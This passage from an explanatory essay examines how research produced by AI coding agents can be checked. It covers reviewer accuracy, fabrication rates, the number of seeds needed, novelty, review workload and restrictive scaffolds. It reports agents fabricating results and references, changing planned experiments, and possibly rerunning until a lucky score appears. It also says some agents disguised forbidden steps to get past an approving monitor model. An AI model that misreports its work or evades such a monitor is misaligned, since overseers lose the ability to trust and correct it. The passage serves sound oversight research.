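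The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose favourable verdict Kirgis and colleagues' agents had cited, scored the papers from their text alone. It also scored 200 human-written papers submitted to the ICLR conference for comparison. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code and logs.

| Papers | Score from the text alone | Score with code and logs |
|---|---|---|
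| ICLR, accepted | 5.59 | — |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| ICLR, rejected | 5.34 | — |
| FARS | 5.06 | — |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 |

The reviewer scored Claude Code's papers, from their text alone, between the rejected and the accepted human ones. This is less impressive than it sounds because the reviewer could barely tell those two groups apart. If its scores are normally distributed with the spreads that Zhang and colleagues report, it ranks an accepted paper above a rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues judged that its written reviews favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers, 52% of the rejected ones and 41% of Claude Code's.

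Reviewers who had access to the code and logs gave all three agents lower scores, and Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. The access may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions. Stronger evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who inspected the papers and files themselves and found three kinds of failure.

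| Share of papers | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: paper does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabrication: false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

False references include invented papers and real papers cited with wrong details. Codex rarely misreported anything but often presented small pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time running them. Codex scored no better with eight faster GPUs, so computing power probably wasn't what limited it. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. Knowing that agents had written the papers may have biased that judgment, but anyone can compare a reported number with the output file. All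 three models are now several generations old, so current agents probably fail in these ways less often.

The 936-agent study tested text-only referees on drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions of them. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones, because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts are flawed, an objection from one of these referees raises the chance that a draft is flawed from 50% to 52%. The reviews cost less than four cents each, but they are too inaccurate to be worth even that price.

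The results were much better when an editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Without the scripts, an editor relying on the referees' labels would have missed those 24. Agents that recomputed headline numbers from saved output files also reproduced every claim they tested.

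Agents were much worse at interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. The journal also flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions.

A similar gap exists in mathematics. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) points out that the formal version of an OpenAI result on matrix multiplication does not fully match the theorem in the text. A proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but somebody still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement.

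### Fresh seeds

Repeating runs is the easiest check to automate, but it can be expensive. The formula for the number of runs needed to compare two agents also applies to two versions of a training script. If each version runs *n* times and single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For the usual 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). This gives

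*n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

| True gain | Runs of each version | Runs of the new version if the old average is already well known |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 2 |
| σ | 16 | 8 |
| σ/2 | 64 | 32 |
| σ/4 | 256 | 128 |

When only a few runs are needed, the rule underestimates the number because it treats σ as known. If a reviewer estimates σ from the same four runs of each version, the chance of detecting a gain of 2σ is about 65%, and it takes six runs of each to get above 80%. Testing many candidates also requires a stricter threshold. If ten useless changes each have a 5% chance of appearing significant, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% for each candidate corrects for this but raises the 16 in the formula to about 27.

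Confirming a gain of half a standard deviation requires 128 runs in total, so whether this is practical for a loop depends on the length of each run. With autoresearch's five-minute experiments, 128 runs take about 11 hours on one GPU. With runs of 24 GPU-hours, like Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO experiment, they take 3,072 GPU-hours, more than the total budget Epoch AI gave each agent.

Late gains are the hardest to confirm. In the AutoSOTA logs that *Rehearse* analyses, the average gain from a successful change shrank by a factor of 12. The number of runs needed to confirm a gain grows with the square of that factor, so a late gain takes 144 times as many runs as an early one. If four runs of each version are enough to confirm a typical early gain, a typical late gain takes 576 runs of each.

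*Rehearse* also compares its own experiment loop with a standard one on a forecasting task, using five seeds for each. The standard loop reduced the error by 40% on average and the new loop by 54%. But with one seed the standard loop did better, 59.9% to 50.2%, so running only that seed would have led to the wrong conclusion. The standard deviation was about 9 points, so by the formula, each loop needs about seven runs.

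A failed experiment may need repeating as well. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that its most distinctive claim did not replicate. An earlier draft treated zero successes in 14 attempts as a limit of the method, but all 14 came from a single training run. Across five seeds, the success rate ranged from 0% to 86%. Testing the same trained model more often would not have revealed this, because every attempt would depend on the same unlucky training run. The same mistake probably affects many of the 552 abstracts from the 936-agent study. With four runs of each version, an experiment misses a real gain of one standard deviation more than two thirds of the time.

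*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* shows how software can limit the number of reruns needed. It groups experiments that differ only in their seed, ranks the resulting designs, and reruns the best few on seeds not used in the search. It starts with one new seed and adds a second only if the result is inconclusive. The software credits a gain only if it exceeds the seed noise by a set margin and the design meets its constraints on every seed. As the table shows, one or two seeds can confirm only large gains, so a small improvement would need more seeds. Software outside the agent's control should also start the reruns and report all of them, because an agent that chooses which ones to report can rerun a design until it gets a lucky score and report only that.

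### Is it new?

Software can search the literature for similar work and search an agent's logs for signs of copying. Judging the work that passes these checks is harder to automate. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated the novelty and other qualities of ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with these ratings.

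A smaller model that Evans trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and was as consistent as human peer reviewers. So software can learn to predict what scientists will think of an idea. But the scientists favoured ideas similar to their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained on their ratings may therefore reject the most original proposals.

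The 936-agent study compared the novelty of 125 studies by agents on continual learning, their most popular topic, with that of 166 human papers on the topic accepted at major conferences. Maier reports that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test setting the agents had built themselves.

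This comparison exaggerates the difference, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies. In the other comparison, with 202 human preprints that no conference had selected, the agents scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. But two AI judges produced those scores from the text alone, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups tested in the study failed a simple check that used text with the words scrambled. Both comparisons favour people, but neither reliably shows how far ahead they are.

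The same AI judges scored the agents about two points higher for rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports this to mean that the agents produced more rigorous research than people. But according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

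### Does it transfer?

An agent can test a method on a new dataset or a larger model once someone has chosen it, because the testing is ordinary engineering. Choosing the dataset or model requires knowing how people will use the result. Someone had to think of adding noise before Maier and colleagues discovered that their best CT method failed on noisy scans.

The transfer check comes last because it often takes the most resources, and smaller gains need more runs to confirm. The programs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study kept about a third of their improvement when tested on the following year's flights. If the noise stays the same, confirming a gain a third as large takes nine times as many runs. A transfer test with only a few runs may therefore show no significant gain even when a useful part of the original improvement remains.

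### Output is growing faster than review

A person can apply all six checks to one result, but agents produce many. A two-hour expert review at $150 an hour costs $300, more than 30 times the $9 it costs to produce a paper with agents.

Software companies already have this problem. In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 802 developers and found that the company reached this goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

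| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, 11 had no human review. It now has about 310, and 32% of them, or about 99, have no human review, which is roughly nine times as many.

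The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. It would be even less informative for research code. Li's faulty evaluator, for example, never crashed, so nobody had a reason to reverse the change that introduced it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar trend in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code by mid-2026 than in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The rate was 36% of the early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for other changes. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code. These figures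 suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over much more code. Some of the drop in comments per line may be unimportant, since an AI reviewer can catch small mistakes before a person looks.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would question the staff responsible for a piece of research, who would have to answer without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the organization would have to pause any release that depended on it. No laboratory has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time.

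The auditors would examine only a sample of the work, and reviewers of agent research can do the same. If a fault affects a share *f* of all runs, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* randomly chosen runs is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A reviewer has to read 22 runs to have a 90% chance of finding a fault that affects 10% of them, and 45 runs if the fault affects 5%. These numbers are the same whether the agents produced a thousand runs or a million. Reading a sample works well for common faults if the reviewer recognizes them, but it would probably miss a single manipulated run among thousands.

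### Is human code review still necessary?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that routine code no longer needs human approval. Agents can find defects, enforce standards and explain changes more cheaply than people, who spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review at large organizations. Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people approve it, because people can't keep up and start approving anything that looks right and passes its tests. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible, and would step in whenever the reviewing agents were uncertain.

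Data from He et al. support part of this. Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the AI mandate. But *The End of Code Review* is a position paper with no new experiments, and the research cases raise several difficulties for its argument.

Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, where existing tests determine whether a fix is correct, but new research code often has no such tests. In Li's campaign, the evaluator ran normally and produced plausible scores from the wrong data. A reviewing agent that missed the problem would have reported no uncertainty, so it would not have called in a person.

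To catch missed defects, Monperrus proposes having several agents, possibly based on different models, review the same code and agree on it. This helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20% still do. Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent study shared blind spots because many used the same families of models. Torres describes a protein-design team that assigned one agent to review the others. This helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

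The author of the code may also try to deceive the reviewer. Monperrus acknowledges there is no complete defence against instructions hidden in code, and treats them mainly as a risk from outside attackers. In a research loop, the deception can come from the agent that wrote the code. Some of Anthropic's agents tried to disguise forbidden steps to get them past the model that approved their code.

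A good review is useful only if it changes the research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received accurate criticism and mostly responded by adding caveats, so someone must have the authority to reject the result.

Monperrus's proposal is reasonable for routine changes with good tests. It is much riskier for evaluators, data splits and acceptance thresholds, where one silent fault can invalidate thousands of experiments. These files are usually short and seldom change, so people have time to read them closely even if they read little else.

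Scientists also want to check things that a code review would not cover. In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), Ai2, a research institute that develops open models, describes interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several compared AI answers with the original publications because they worried about subtle errors and about tools that find only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. Much of this is record-keeping, which software does well, but records alone do not settle who is responsible for a finding. The interviewees wanted it to be clear who had verified a result and would stand behind it.

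The interviews also raised a longer-term problem. If new researchers never do the work themselves, fewer people will be able to check it. One early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach later. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these views are, particularly since Ai2 drew on a network of researchers from its earlier surveys.

### Keeping repairs out of the run

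Human review takes less time if agents cannot change the important code during a run. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to optical pooled screens, in which scientists alter different genes in a large mixture of cells, photograph the cells, and read a genetic barcode in each one to identify its altered gene. An existing program called Brieflow analyses the images, but each experiment needs many settings and can fail in many ways.

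Their scaffold, Brieflow-auto, lets Claude Code run the program under fixed rules:

1. The researcher describes the experiment, reviews the full plan and approves the start. In two reruns of old experiments, the agent had to ask about only six and nine of 212 settings.
2. The agent tunes settings within ranges that the developers have set. It may not change the program's code or the quality thresholds.
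3. If a known problem occurs, such as a job running out of memory, the scaffold applies a prepared remedy and resumes the job.
4. If the problem is unknown or a quality check fails, the run pauses for a person.
5. If the fault is in the program itself, the agent reports it and proposes a fix that keeps existing features working. The people who maintain Brieflow review the fix and release it for later runs.

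Di Bernardo and colleagues tried this on a drug experiment that Brieflow was not designed for. The experiment used an unsupported microscope format, a different method of reading barcodes and a different kind of comparison between cells. Each failure led to a proposed fix. Some proposals did not fit the way the code was organized, so the maintainers had to adapt them before accepting them. Li's system, by contrast, let a language model patch the code and put the experiment straight back in the queue. That was faster, but nobody had to approve a patch before the next results depended on it.

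On five older experiments, the agent's runs confidently matched 3.8 to 39.2% more cells to a single gene than the original manual analyses. Di Bernardo and colleagues point out that this measures how many cells the program matched, not how many it matched correctly. Because the agent chose the settings, it could in principle have raised the count by accepting more doubtful matches. A real improvement is more likely because both analyses used the same code to assign barcodes, and the share of readings that matched a known barcode also rose where both analyses recorded it. Confirming the improvement would require a set of cells whose correct genes are already known.
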